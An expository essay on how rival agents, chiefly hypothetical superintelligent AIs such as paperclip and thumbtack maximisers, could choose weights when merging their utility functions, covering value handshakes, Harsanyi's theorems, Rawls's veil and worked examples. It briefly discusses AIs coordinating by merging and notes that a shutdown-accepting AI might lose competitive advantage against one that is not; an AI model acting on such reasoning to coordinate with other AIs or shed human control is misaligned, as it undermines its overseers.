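# Harsanyi's impartial observer and Rawls's veil of ignorance as ways to choose the weights when rival agents merge their objectives

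## What it means to merge two agents' objectives, and what the weights decide

A value handshake is an agreement by which rival agents replace themselves with a single successor that pursues a mix of their goals. The idea comes from speculation about advanced AI, where the rivals are usually two very capable systems with incompatible aims, and the handshake is an alternative to war. Each agent has a utility function, which assigns every outcome a number for how good it is by that agent's standards. The successor's objective multiplies each agent's function by a number called the merger weight, and these weights set the terms of the deal.

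Dai (2008) proposed an early version of this idea in *trade or merge?*, a post to SL4, a mailing list about superhuman AI. If two firms cooperate by trading, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each side hides information. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems but have to keep spending money to make managers and staff act in the owners' interest. Two AIs might avoid that expense by building a third AI to maximise a weighted average of their utility functions, checking during construction that it will do so, and giving it everything they own. Dai concluded that any society of AIs might end up merging into one. A later essay, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, adds a concern for AI safety: an AI that lets humans shut it down or alter it could probably not merge with one that doesn't, and would lose a competitive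 advantage.

The best-known illustration comes from Scott Alexander's half-joking April Fools' Day essay *The Hour I First Believed* (Slate Star Codex, 2018). Humans have built an AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips, aliens in Andromeda have built one that wants thumbtacks, and the two meet. Either could lose a war outright. Even the winner would have used resources on weapons instead of its goal, might be too weak to resist a third party, and might face a loser willing to wreck the universe out of spite. Fighting is also rather pointless because both can predict the result. If both know that the paperclip AI has a 60% chance of winning and the thumbtack AI 40%, they can rewrite themselves as one agent that pursues paperclips and thumbtacks "in a 60-40 mix". Alexander prefers this to giving each side half the universe, because the merged agent can use every resource for whichever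 product it suits better.

The weights here come from military strength. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, thinks this is unavoidable and that compromises between competing powers will always favour the stronger side, whatever our intuitions about fairness.

Another way to choose the weights is to ask what the two agents would agree to if neither knew which of them it would be. Philosophers call this condition a veil of ignorance. The economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls gave the two classic accounts of how to choose behind it. Harsanyi's chooser assumes an equal chance of being each party and maximises expected utility, the average of the possible utilities weighted by their probabilities. Rawls's parties pick the arrangement in which the worst position is best, a rule known as maximin. Slate Star Codex similarly suggests that agents might give the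 weak more than their strength would earn, so as to do better if they had been the weak ones.

### Utility and its arbitrary unit

The utilities in a merger are the kind John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern defined in 1944, based on an agent's preferences among gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) sets out the four conditions those preferences must meet. The agent can compare any two gambles (completeness). If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C (transitivity). If B ranks between A and C, some probability mix of A and C is exactly as good as B (continuity). Mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, never reverses the agent's preference between them (independence).

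If an agent's preferences meet these conditions, we can assign numbers to outcomes so that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected number. Those numbers are the agent's von Neumann–Morgenstern (VNM) utility function.

Continuity also gives us a way to measure utilities. We assign 1 to the agent's best outcome and 0 to its worst. To measure an outcome in between, we compare getting it for certain with a gamble between the best and worst outcomes. Its utility is the chance of the best outcome that makes the agent indifferent between the two options. If that chance is 70%, the outcome has utility 0.7.

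The choice of 1 and 0 was arbitrary, though, because multiplying every number by the same positive constant and adding any constant gives new numbers that describe the same preferences equally well. The encyclopedia compares this to converting Celsius to Fahrenheit by multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32. The comparison is a little less apt when there are two agents. Two thermometers can be calibrated against each other because both respond to the same heat, but A's and B's preferences among gambles contain no common quantity that would show how many of A's units equal one of B's. A merger still requires some choice of units, and how to make that choice is a separate dispute.

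### The Pareto frontier

In the example used below, agents A and B divide one unit of resources. A receives x and B receives the remaining 1 − x. A's utility is x and B's is √(1 − x), so each agent's utility is 0 if it receives nothing and 1 if it receives everything.

The two agents differ in their attitude to risk. A values every unit of resources equally, as a paperclip maximiser values every clip, so half the resources is as good to A as a 50% chance of all of them. B gets most of what it cares about from the first units, and a quarter of the resources already gives it a utility of 0.5. B would want about a 71% chance of all the resources before it gave up a certain half, since √0.5 is roughly 0.71.

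The Pareto frontier is the set of outcomes in which no agent can gain without another losing. Here it contains every division that wastes nothing. In terms of the agents' utilities u_A and u_B, the frontier is the curve u_A = 1 − u_B². It runs from A having everything (utilities 1 and 0) to B having everything (0 and 1) and bulges outward in between.

That bulge makes a deal worth having. Suppose A and B fight for everything. Even if the fight wastes nothing, their expected utilities lie on the straight line between the two ends of the curve, and an even fight gives each of them 0.5. If they instead agree to give B a quarter of the resources, B still gets 0.5 and A gets 0.75. Tomasik makes the same point with ecologists who want to preserve wild nature and animal welfarists who want to end the suffering in it. Each side has a 50% chance of getting its way, which it values at 100, so each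 expects 50 from a fight. A compromise that removes much of the suffering but spares the species the ecologists care about most might be worth 60 to each side.

### How weights pick a point on the frontier

Call A's merger weight w and B's 1 − w. The successor then maximises

w·u_A + (1 − w)·u_B.

(A theorem of Harsanyi's addresses why the merged objective should be a sum.) Engineers also use weighted sums to trade one design goal against another, and *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) gives the basic facts. If all the weights are positive, any outcome that maximises the sum lies on the frontier. But every outcome on the frontier maximises some weighted sum only if the outer edge of the set of achievable outcomes has no dents. No choice of weights will reach the outcomes inside a dent.

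Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, let the merged agent choose a policy at random at the start and then stick with it. The expected utilities of such a mixture lie on the straight line between those of the policies being mixed, so mixing fills in any dents in the frontier. Every policy on the frontier then maximises the weighted sum for some pair of weights.

In the example, if A's utility is plotted on the horizontal axis and B's on the vertical axis, all outcomes with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line with slope −w/(1 − w). As this line moves outward, the last point where it touches the frontier is the outcome the successor will choose. More weight on A makes the line steeper and moves that point towards A's end of the frontier.

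Calculus gives the exact spot. Substituting the two utility functions, the successor maximises w·x + (1 − w)·√(1 − x). Moving a sliver of resources from B to A raises the first term at the rate w and lowers the second at the rate (1 − w)/(2√(1 − x)). At an optimum short of the ends these rates are equal, and since √(1 − x) is B's utility,

u_B = (1 − w)/(2w).

A's share, and so A's utility, is 1 minus the square of that. The formula holds for w above 1/3. At 1/3 or below, B gets everything.

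The curvature of the frontier matters. Suppose both agents valued resources linearly, with utilities x and 1 − x. The frontier would be a straight line, and any weight on A above one half would give A the whole unit. At exactly one half, every division would give the same sum, so the weights would not choose between them. *Trade-off invariance for weighted scalarizations in multi-objective optimization* (2026) works through such a case and proves that these ties are rare. For almost every choice of weights, the optimal solutions do not differ in what they give each party. On a straight frontier, that means one agent gets everything.

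If one AI's objective is the number of paperclips and the other's is the number of thumbtacks, and all matter serves equally well for both, a successor that weights them at 0.6 and 0.4 makes only paperclips. If some resources suit one product better than the other, as Alexander points out, the successor would also make thumbtacks from any material that yields more than one and a half times as many thumbtacks as paperclips. But the mix would then depend on which materials the universe contains, so there is no reason to expect a 60 to 40 split.

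Ten years earlier, Dai (2008) described a version of the problem in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*. A paperclip AI and a staple AI each score 1 if at least 60% of the universe becomes their product and 0 otherwise, so they cannot both succeed. A successor that adds the two scores will pursue whichever goal is more likely to succeed, even if the difference is slight, and the other AI, expecting this, will refuse to merge. A coin toss between the two goals would give each a fair chance, but an expected-utility maximiser never ranks a coin toss strictly above both of its possible outcomes. The agents could still toss the coin themselves before merging and build a successor that pursues the winning goal.

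Fixed weights also require the two agents to have the same beliefs. In a cake-sharing example from Critch and Russell, Alice and Bob each get utility 20 from half a cake and 30 from a whole one. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If a robot gives Alice the whole cake when it is red and Bob the whole cake when it is green, each expects a utility of 27, compared with 20 from an even split. No robot that maximises a fixed weighted sum once it has seen the cake can match this for both of them. The efficient robot in effect settles a bet between them, shifting its weights towards whoever predicted better. In the running example, A and B have no facts to disagree about, so a single fixed w is enough.

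### Weights are not shares

Weights of 60 and 40 apply to the two agents' objectives in the formula, so they don't generally give the agents 60% and 40% of the resources.

| Weight on A | Weight on B | A's share (and utility) | B's share | B's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.67 | 0% (0) | 100% | 1 |
| 0.41 | 0.59 | 50% (0.50) | 50% | 0.71 |
| 0.44 | 0.56 | 60% (0.60) | 40% | 0.63 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 75% (0.75) | 25% | 0.50 |
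| 0.60 | 0.40 | 89% (0.89) | 11% | 0.33 |

Equal weights give A three quarters of the resources, even though the successor has no bias towards A. It gives each small amount of resources to whichever agent gains more utility from it. B is easily satisfied, so once it has a quarter of the resources, A gains more from the rest. With weights of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, B's utility is 0.4/1.2, or one third, and its share of the resources is only a ninth.

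So "60-40" could describe two different contracts between these agents. If the numbers are weights, B gets 11% of the resources, and whether it would sign depends on what it could expect from a war. If they are shares of the resources, A's weight must be about 0.44, which is less than B's, even though A is supposed to be the stronger party.

The division also depends on the arbitrary unit in which each agent's utility is measured. Doubling all of B's utilities, so that they equal 2√(1 − x) and run from 0 to 2, does not change B's preferences or which gambles it would accept. But with equal weights the successor now maximises x + 2√(1 − x), which is largest at x = 0, so A's share falls from three quarters to nothing. To restore the old division, the agents would have to give A twice B's weight, two thirds against one third. The choice of zero does not affect the division in a weighted sum,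 because adding 5 to all of B's utilities raises the successor's score for every division by the same amount.

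## Harsanyi's aggregation theorem: why the merged objective is a weighted sum

The designers of a successor could combine two utility functions in many ways, such as multiplying them or giving extra credit for equal outcomes. The usual reason for adding them comes from Harsanyi's (1955) *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. Mongin and Pivato (2018) recount in *Social evaluation under risk and uncertainty* that Harsanyi had sketched the impartial observer argument in a few lines two years earlier, and that the 1955 paper added a second argument, now known as the aggregation theorem. Both arguments apply von Neumann and Morgenstern's decision theory to the welfare of a society.

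Harsanyi had human societies in mind, but the mathematics requires only coherent preferences among gambles. In *Harsányi's Utilitarian Theorem*, Hänni (2023) lists possible applications that include alien species agreeing to pursue common goals.

The theorem has three premises:

- Each agent's preferences among gambles satisfy the four VNM conditions.
- The merged agent's preferences satisfy them too.
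- If every agent is indifferent between two gambles, so is the merged agent. Economists call this condition Pareto indifference.

It follows that the merged agent's utility function is a weighted sum of the agents' functions plus a constant. For A and B,

u_M = a·u_A + b·u_B + c.

The constant c doesn't affect any choice. If a and b are positive, dividing each by their sum gives the merger weights w and 1 − w.

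Pareto indifference prevents the successor from having goals of its own. Harsanyi wanted moral judgments to exclude any supposed interests of a state beyond those of its citizens. In a merger, if neither A nor B cares whether the successor survives once its work is done, the successor can't care either.

### Why a sum

The running example shows where the addition comes from. Suppose the successor can destroy resources as well as hand them out. Let its utility be 0 if it destroys everything, a if A gets everything and b if B gets everything. We want to find its utility for giving A three quarters and B one quarter, a division that A values at 0.75 and B at 0.5.

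In one coin toss, heads produces this division and tails destroys everything. In another, heads gives A its three quarters and destroys the rest, while tails gives B its quarter and destroys the rest. Under either toss, A has an even chance of getting three quarters and B has an even chance of getting one quarter, so both agents are indifferent between the tosses, and the successor must be too. The successor's utility for a toss is the average of its utilities for heads and tails, so its utility for the division must equal its utility for A's three quarters alone plus its utility for B's quarter alone.

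A is indifferent between three quarters of the resources and a 75% chance of all of them. If B gets nothing either way, B is indifferent too, so the successor's utility for A's three quarters alone is 0.75a. By the same reasoning, its utility for B's quarter alone is 0.5b. The successor therefore values the division at 0.75a + 0.5b, a weighted sum of the agents' own utilities.

This proof comes from *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk 2025), which uses fruit instead of resources. It relies mainly on the comparison of coin tosses. In the first toss the agents win or lose together, and in the second exactly one of them wins. Someone who cared about equality might well prefer the first, but the premises require the successor to be indifferent.

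The proof also relies on the successor being able to give A its part without giving B anything. If nothing can be destroyed, the second coin toss is impossible. Harsanyi's own proof needed an assumption of this kind but didn't state it. According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, Michael Resnik pointed this out in 1983, and Harsanyi made the assumption explicit only in 1992. They consider the assumption harmless in ethics, which can deal with merely possible situations, but it is less harmless in a contract about what a particular machine will do.

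The theorem doesn't need the assumption, and Kim Border's *More on Harsanyi's Utilitarian Cardinal Welfare Theorem* (1985) gives one proof without it. In *Social Choice Theory in the Case of Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities* (1989), Coulhon and Mongin found further technical mistakes in a later version of Harsanyi's proof and gave a short replacement. The idea behind it can be drawn as a picture for two agents.

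We can plot every gamble as a point whose coordinates are A's and B's expected utilities. A mixture of two gambles lies on the straight line between their points, so the points form a convex set, one that contains the whole line segment between any two of its members. Both agents are indifferent between two gambles at the same point, so the successor must give those gambles the same utility. We can therefore draw the successor's utility as a height above each point.

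The successor maximises expected utility, so its utility for a 30–70 mixture of two gambles is the 30–70 average of its utilities for them. The height therefore changes at a constant rate along any straight line on the map. A flat sheet can pass through the heights of any three points that aren't all on one line. Every point inside the triangle they form is a mixture of the corners, so its height is on the sheet. A straight line connects any point outside the triangle to the interior. The heights along the part of the line inside the triangle are on the sheet, and because the height changes at a constant rate along the whole line, the height at the outside point is on the sheet too. The successor's utility is therefore a·u_A + b·u_B + c, the equation of a flat sheet.

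If the merged objective is not a weighted sum, the successor will sometimes choose an option when both agents would prefer another. Suppose the designers add the two utilities and subtract a fifth of the gap between them, to favour equal outcomes. The successor has to choose between tossing a coin for all the resources and an outcome that gives each agent a certain utility of 0.45. The winner of the toss would get a utility of 1 and the loser 0, so the toss scores 0.8. The certain outcome has no gap and scores 0.9, so the successor picks it. But both agents would prefer the toss, which gives each an expected utility of 0.5.

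### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem restricts the weights very little, and how much it restricts them depends on how the successor must respond when the agents agree. Pivato's *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, which condenses results that the economist John Weymark had set out separately, gives the following possibilities.

| Condition on the successor | Possible weights |
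|---|---|
| It is indifferent whenever both agents are | Positive, zero or negative |
| It also finds p at least as good as q whenever both agents do | Positive or zero |
| It also strictly prefers p if, in addition, one agent does | Positive only |

Harsanyi's original premise is the weakest of these. As Hänni notes, a successor that tried to make both agents as miserable as possible would satisfy it, because the successor would be indifferent whenever both agents were. In *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, Pitis (2023) keeps the weak premise so that a group can go against a sociopath's wishes when everyone else is indifferent.

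Two agents negotiating a merger would surely insist on more than that. But the middle condition still allows a weight of 1 on A and 0 on B, since a successor that just obeys A will agree with any preference that A and B share. The strongest condition requires both weights to be positive, but even this gives B little protection. Weights of 0.999 and 0.001 satisfy it, and in the running example they leave B with about a quarter of a millionth of the resources.

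The weights are also not always unique. Suppose A and B both want paperclips and have the same utility function. Weights of 0.5 and 0.5 then describe the same successor as weights of 0.9 and 0.1. To rule this out, we need a condition called independent prospects, which requires that for each agent there are two gambles between which that agent has a preference and everyone else is indifferent. Coulhon and Mongin proved that this condition holds exactly when no agent's utility function is a weighted sum of the others' plus a constant.

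The running example satisfies this condition. A is indifferent between getting half of the resources for certain and a coin toss for all of them, while B much prefers the certain half. B is indifferent between getting a quarter for certain and the coin toss, while A prefers the split in which B gets a quarter and A gets the rest. The ratio of A's weight to B's is therefore unique for any given successor that respects unanimity.

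The theorem starts from a given successor, a merged agent that already has preferences, and finds the weights that describe those preferences. A and B haven't built their successor yet, so they learn only that it should have some pair of weights, not which pair.

The economist Amartya Sen objected along these lines that Harsanyi hadn't derived utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's utility with equal weights. In *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (1994), Mongin agrees that equal weights need a separate requirement of symmetry. That requirement can't be stated for one fixed set of utility functions, because it concerns what would happen if the agents swapped utilities. In *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (2018), d'Aspremont and Mongin therefore let the utilities vary and add a condition called anonymity. If A's utility is 0.75 and B's is 0.5, for example, the merged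 agent must be indifferent to swapping the two numbers. Together with the VNM conditions and respect for unanimity, anonymity implies equal weights.

But it also treats a utility of 0.75 as the same amount for both agents, which assumes a common unit. Harsanyi's impartial observer, a separate argument for equal weights, also needs such a unit. Harsanyi accepted that the aggregation theorem was less informative about morality than the impartial observer argument, but thought it had the advantage of "almost trivial" assumptions.

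### Fairness and the coin toss

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond argued against one of those assumptions, that a fair collective decision has to satisfy the VNM conditions. He objected in particular to independence.

Suppose A and B both want a reactor that only one of them can use. Each has utility 1 if it gets the reactor and 0 if it doesn't, and the successor weights them equally. The successor is then indifferent between giving the reactor to A and giving it to B. Diamond's intuition was that tossing a coin is better than simply giving it to one of them, because both get a chance.

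Independence rules this out. The successor is indifferent between "A gets the reactor" and "B gets the reactor", and under independence, mixing both options with the same chance of the same outcome can't create a preference between them. If each is mixed with a 50% chance that A gets the reactor, the first becomes A getting it for certain and the second becomes the coin toss. The successor must therefore be indifferent between giving A the reactor outright and tossing a coin for it.

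Many people share Diamond's intuition. As Sharadin explains in *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims*, the philosopher John Broome holds that fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. When the good can't be divided, the nearest substitute is a weighted lottery. If A's claim is one and a half times as strong as B's, A should have a 60% chance of getting the reactor and B a 40% chance.

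Harsanyi replied in 1975 that the rules of rational choice apply to social decisions as well as personal ones, and that attaching moral value to artificial lotteries would lead to very strange policies. Another problem is that if the successor prefers a coin toss to giving A the reactor, it will prefer to toss again when the coin lands in A's favour.

The successor could favour the toss without violating independence if it treated the toss as part of the outcome. "A gets the reactor after a fair toss" might then be better than "A gets the reactor by decree". But Pareto indifference applies to these more detailed outcomes too. If A and B care only about who has the reactor, both are indifferent to whether there was a toss, so the successor must be as well. Fairness can therefore count only if at least one of the agents cares about it. People usually do, because they resent being passed over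 without a chance, but a paperclip maximiser would care only about the effect on the number of paperclips.

So Diamond's objection is a good one against using the theorem as a complete account of justice among people, but it is weaker against using the theorem to design a successor for two single-minded AIs. The AIs may still want a lottery before they merge, but for a different reason. An agent that would otherwise get nothing prefers some chance of getting something.

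### Agents that disagree about the facts

The theorem also assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities to the same events. That is reasonable for dice. For one-off events such as a future war, it's unclear that objective probabilities exist, according to *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (2022), and rational agents may disagree about how likely the events are. Mongin showed in 1995 that Harsanyi's theorem fails if agents disagree about probabilities. He later attributed this to what he called spurious unanimity, in which agents favour the same plan for incompatible reasons.

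Alice and Bob's bet on the colour of a cake is an example of this. Both prefer the bet to an even split, but only because each expects to win. Their utilities add up to 30 whoever wins the bet, and to 40 if they split the cake evenly. So anyone who weights their utilities equally will prefer the split, whatever colour they expect the cake to be.

It isn't obvious that a merged agent should accept such a bet. Pitis prefers to use one set of probabilities for everyone, such as the merged agent's own, and observes that the bet leads to worse results overall if the merged agent is better informed than the parties. This is sensible advice for a government, but A and B will each judge the contract by their own beliefs before signing it. If another contract looks better to both of them, they have good reason to sign that one instead.

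Critch and Russell worked out what the successor must do to be Pareto-optimal in this sense. Let o stand for everything the successor has observed so far. At each step it should choose the action that maximises

w·P_A(o)·E_A[u_A] + (1 − w)·P_B(o)·E_B[u_B].

Here P_A(o) is the probability that A's original beliefs assigned to those observations, taking the successor's past actions as given. E_A[u_A] is the utility A would now expect from the action, and the terms for B work the same way. These expectations depend on what the successor will do later, so we solve for the last step first and work backwards. A policy is Pareto-optimal if and only if it follows this rule for some pair of starting weights.

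We can reinterpret the weights as probabilities. Suppose a hidden coin toss has placed the successor in one of two worlds. A's world works as A believes, and only A's utility matters there. B's world is the equivalent for B. The probability of A's world is w. The best policy under this uncertainty also maximises the weighted sum of the utilities that A and B expect at the start. As evidence comes in, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the world in which that evidence was more likely. The successor's weights therefore shift as though it were learning whose world it is in.

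Suppose the successor will take two readings from an instrument before it divides the resources between A and B. The readings have no effect on what the resources are worth. A thinks each has a 2/3 chance of coming out high, B thinks the chance is 1/3, and both treat the readings as independent. The starting weights are 2/3 for A and 1/3 for B, a ratio of 2 to 1. Each high reading doubles this ratio, because A thought it twice as likely as B did, and each low reading halves it. After one high reading the ratio is 4 to 1, and after a second it is 8 to 1.

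| Readings | A's estimate of the chance | B's estimate of the chance | Final weights, A to B | A's share (and utility) | B's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both high | 4/9 | 1/9 | 8 to 1 | 99.6% (0.996) | 0.06 |
| One of each | 4/9 | 4/9 | 2 to 1 | 94% (0.94) | 0.25 |
| Both low | 1/9 | 4/9 | 1 to 2 | 0% (0) | 1 |

When each agent averages over the readings using its own estimates, A expects a utility of 0.86 and B expects 0.56. A successor with fixed, equal weights would give them 0.75 and 0.5, which is worse for both. A successor that ignored the readings and guaranteed B 0.56 could give A only 0.68.

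This extra value exists only in the agents' expectations, as in any bet. A starts with twice B's weight but loses everything if the instrument reads low twice. Critch and Russell also assume the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Two AIs that could inspect each other's evidence might settle most of their disagreements before they merged. If they ended up with the same beliefs, P_A(o) and P_B(o) would always be equal and cancel out, leaving Harsanyi's fixed weights.

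Differences in patience have a similar effect. In an example from Pitis, an agent combines two objectives, play and work. A day of play is worth 0.5 under the first objective, and each day of delay halves that value. A day of work is worth 0.3 under the second and loses only a tenth of its value with each day of delay. The summed score is 3.00 for working forever from the start, 3.20 for playing one day first, and 3.18 for playing two days first.

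So the agent plays today and plans to start work tomorrow. But if it adds the objectives with equal weights again the next day, it gets the same figures and plays another day. If it keeps doing this, it plays forever, which scores only 1.00.

To carry out its original plan, the agent has to keep judging its options from the standpoint of the first day. By the second day, play counts at half its original weight and work at nine tenths, so starting work beats another day of play by 2.70 to 2.68. Pitis proved more generally that if the objectives can discount the future at different rates, no merged agent can satisfy the VNM conditions, respect unanimous indifference and stick to its plans while computing its rewards from the present situation alone. To do all three, it also has to keep track of how long it has been running. In a merger between a patient AI and an impatient one, the successor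 would mostly serve the impatient one early on and the patient one later.

### Flat frontiers and lotteries over weights

Even if A and B share all their beliefs and are equally patient, the weighted sum may be of little use to them. If their utilities are x and 1 − x, the frontier is straight, and maximizing the sum gives everything to the agent with more weight.

The theorem still holds in this case, but we learn almost nothing from the weights. As long as nothing is wasted, whatever A gains B loses, so no pair of gambles matters to only one of them and the independent prospects condition fails. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the successor's objective simplifies to 0.2x + 0.4, and with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, it simplifies to 0.8x + 0.1. Both are highest when A has everything, so the agents might have bargained for a long time between 60–40 and 90–10 without changing what the successor does.

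They could give the successor equal weights and tell it to break ties with a 60–40 split, but the split would apply only in an exact tie. If B's resources yielded 1% more utility than expected, the successor would maximise 0.5x + 0.505(1 − x) and give everything to B.

A more robust solution is to bargain over probabilities and then draw the weights by lottery. A and B might agree on a 60% chance of a successor that puts all its weight on A's goal and a 40% chance of one that puts all its weight on B's. Their expected utilities are 0.6 and 0.4, the same as from a 60–40 division. The lottery also has the same odds as the war between the paperclip and thumbtack AIs, without the losses from fighting. A slight error about yields no longer matters much, and neither does the unit of utility, since doubling all of B's numbers doesn't change a 40% chance. The successor doesn't need to prefer lotteries,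 because the agents hold the draw before they build it.

Dai's paperclip and staple AIs could toss a coin before merging. The toss is a lottery of this kind, and it makes their set of achievable outcomes convex.

When the frontier bulges outward, as in the running example, a lottery over weights is inefficient. An even chance of weighting A at 0.5 or at 0.6 gives A an expected utility of 0.819 and B 0.417. A successor with a fixed weight in between could give B the same 0.417 and A 0.826. The loss is small because the two weights are close. An even chance of weighting A at 0 or at 1 would leave the agents no better off than an even fight that wasted nothing.

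## Harsanyi's impartial observer: where equal weights come from

The aggregation theorem gives A and B good reason to build a successor that maximises a weighted sum, but leaves them free to choose almost any weights. Harsanyi's other argument, the impartial observer theorem, is for equal weights, on the ground that someone with an equal chance of being A or B would choose them.

The economist William Vickrey had already published the basic idea in 1945, in a single paragraph. Daskal (2015), in *Original Position Models, Trade-offs and Continuity*, notes that Harsanyi maintained he had reached it independently. Harsanyi changed his version a good deal between 1953 and 1977 and never listed all its assumptions. Mongin (2001), in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*, reconstructs the argument and identifies them.

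### From impartiality to an average

Harsanyi's 1953 paper starts from the claim that a moral judgment about how to arrange a society is an impersonal preference, one that doesn't depend on the judge's own place in it. A simple way to make a preference impersonal is to remove the information that would bias it, so Harsanyi modelled impartiality with an observer who doesn't know which member of society they will be. He then treated this ignorance as an equal chance of being each member. Choosing a society becomes a gamble, and a rational gambler maximises expected utility.

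In the running example, the gamble might make the observer B, with B's share of the resources and B's tastes. To judge the gamble, the observer needs extended preferences, which rank positions such as "being A with three quarters of the resources" and "being B with one quarter". These preferences can be very hard to form. In one of Sen's examples, the observer may have to decide whether it is worse to be a devout Muslim who eats pork or a devout Hindu who eats beef.

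Mongin finds that the argument needs four assumptions:

- **VNM rationality.** The observer's extended preferences satisfy the four VNM conditions.
- **Equal chance.** The observer morally prefers one outcome to another exactly when they would rather have an equal chance of being each party in the first than in the second.
- **Consideration of others.** When the observer compares two outcomes for the same party, they agree with that party's own preference.
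- **Uniform extended preference.** All observers have the same extended preferences.

The derivation is short. By the first assumption, there is a VNM utility function v that gives every pair a number. If A receives a share x, an equal chance of being A or B is worth

½·v(x, A) + ½·v(x, B).

By the equal chance assumption, the observer's moral ranking of divisions follows this number. By consideration of others, v(x, A) ranks the divisions as A does, so it can serve as A's utility function, and v(x, B) can serve as B's. The observer therefore ranks divisions by the average of the parties' utilities. For n parties, the formula is

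W(x) = (1/n)·(u_1(x) + … + u_n(x)).

Uniformity ensures that every observer reaches the same formula. The number of parties is fixed, so maximising the average also maximises the sum, and each party has the same weight.

Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark, in *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism*, describe a version in which the observer shares each party's preferences about gambles as well as outcomes, and so adopts that party's attitude to risk. Suppose this observer thinks that having all the resources is equally good whether the observer is A or B, and that having none is equally bad. If having all is assigned a utility of 1 and having none a utility of 0, the observer's utilities match the agents' in the running example, so the best division again gives A three quarters of the resources.

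The weights depend on the observer's comparisons between A and B as much as on the equal chance of being either. Suppose instead that the observer is indifferent between being A with everything for certain and a gamble with a 50% chance of being B with everything and a 50% chance of being B with nothing. Being B with everything is then worth 2, and doubling B's utilities, as before, leaves A with nothing, even though the observer still has an equal chance of being either party. Harsanyi replaces a comparison between two agents with a comparison between one chooser's gambles. A person could at least try to make that comparison, but would still have to settle on a common unit.

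### Forgetting power, or power and goals

Vickrey's observer keeps their own tastes, while Harsanyi's sets them aside. In a later version, from 1960, Vickrey compared the observer to a prospective immigrant choosing between countries, who knows what they like but not what income they would have in each country. Harsanyi's 1953 paper was not clearly different, but in a 1955 footnote he said that the observer should judge each position by the tastes of the person who holds it.

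In a merger, Vickrey's veil would hide only power. The paperclip AI would know that it wanted paperclips, but not whether it was the side with a 60% chance of winning a war. This wouldn't make it impartial if the contract could mention goals, because it would ask for all the weight to go on paperclips whatever its strength, and the thumbtack AI would ask for the same for thumbtacks. Hiding power helps only if the terms refer to "the stronger party" and "the weaker party" instead of to goals.

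Even then, the agents may want different terms. Suppose the contract gives the stronger party a share s and the weaker party the rest, and A and B each think they have an even chance of being the stronger. A values resources linearly, so it expects a utility of one half whatever s is. B's utility is the square root of its share, so it expects ½√s + ½√(1 − s), which is highest when the parties share equally. A is indifferent, so they can agree on an even split. But if A enjoyed risk, it would want one party to take everything, and the two would disagree even behind the veil.

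Vickrey's result avoids such disagreements by assuming that everyone has the same VNM preferences. Mongin agrees with the economist Prasanta Pattanaik that this assumption is hard to accept, because people differ in their attitudes to risk and there seems to be no reason why they shouldn't. Mongin also doubts that an observer who judges every position by their own tastes is impartial enough to make a moral judgment.

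Harsanyi's veil would hide both power and goals. The observer has no reason to favour paperclips, because they don't know whether they will want any. Military strength doesn't appear in the formula, so the observer with the original comparisons gives A three quarters of the resources whether A's chance of winning a war is 60% or 99%.

### Impartial observers who disagree

Mongin's fourth assumption, that all observers have the same extended preferences, is easy to overlook, and Harsanyi's formal statement of the argument in 1977 left it out. Without it, each observer i has a separate formula,

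W_i(x) = (1/n)·(u_i1(x) + … + u_in(x)),

where u_ij is observer i's version of party j's utility. Mongin calls this the "Many Impartial Observers" theorem. In the running example, observers who disagree about how good it is to be B with everything can recommend very different divisions, although they all assume an equal chance and respect each party's tastes.

Harsanyi argued that informed observers would agree. On his account, "being B" means being subject to the causes that gave B its preferences. The same psychological laws govern everyone, so all observers who knew those laws would calculate the same utility for anyone in any situation under any set of causes. Harsanyi admitted that this was far-fetched as a description of actual psychology, and any such laws might not cover machines.

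Mongin grants Harsanyi the laws but rejects his conclusion. The laws would let observers predict how well an outcome satisfies each party's preferences, but predicting satisfaction is not the same as preferring one life to another. In a fable Mongin adapts from La Fontaine, a rich, worried banker would rather be a poor, light-hearted shoemaker, while the shoemaker would rather be the banker. Both can understand the two lives perfectly and still disagree about which is better to have.

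This seems right, and it is a serious problem for a merger, because A and B may get different weights if each consults an impartial observer. Pattanaik suggested in 1968 that society could apply Harsanyi's aggregation theorem to the observers' moral rankings, but this would require weights on the observers, so A and B would face their original problem again. Greaves and Lederman (2017), in *Aggregating extended preferences*, find another difficulty, related to Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no rule for combining people's rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. They recommend looking for rules that give up one of those conditions, the requirement that the group's ranking of two options depend only on how individuals rank those two.

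### Why an equal chance?

Harsanyi argued from impartiality to ignorance and then from ignorance to equal probabilities. Mongin thinks neither step is logically compelling and the second is especially easy to criticise. That step relies on the principle of insufficient reason, which Laplace applied to complete ignorance. Under this principle, we should treat possibilities as equally likely if we have no reason to think one more likely than another.

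One problem is that the weights depend on how the observer counts the possibilities. Suppose B is an alliance of two AIs with the same goal. If the observer counts goals, they have a one in two chance of being on A's side. If they count machines, they have a one in three chance, and giving A's goal a weight of one third in the merger leaves A with nothing. Ignorance gives the observer no reason to prefer either way of counting.

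Rawls also rejected the principle and concluded that the parties shouldn't use probabilities at all. Mongin explores a position between Rawls's and Harsanyi's, in which the observer has probabilities but they needn't be equal. This fits a common form of Bayesian decision theory, which requires a rational agent to have probabilities but doesn't fix their starting values.

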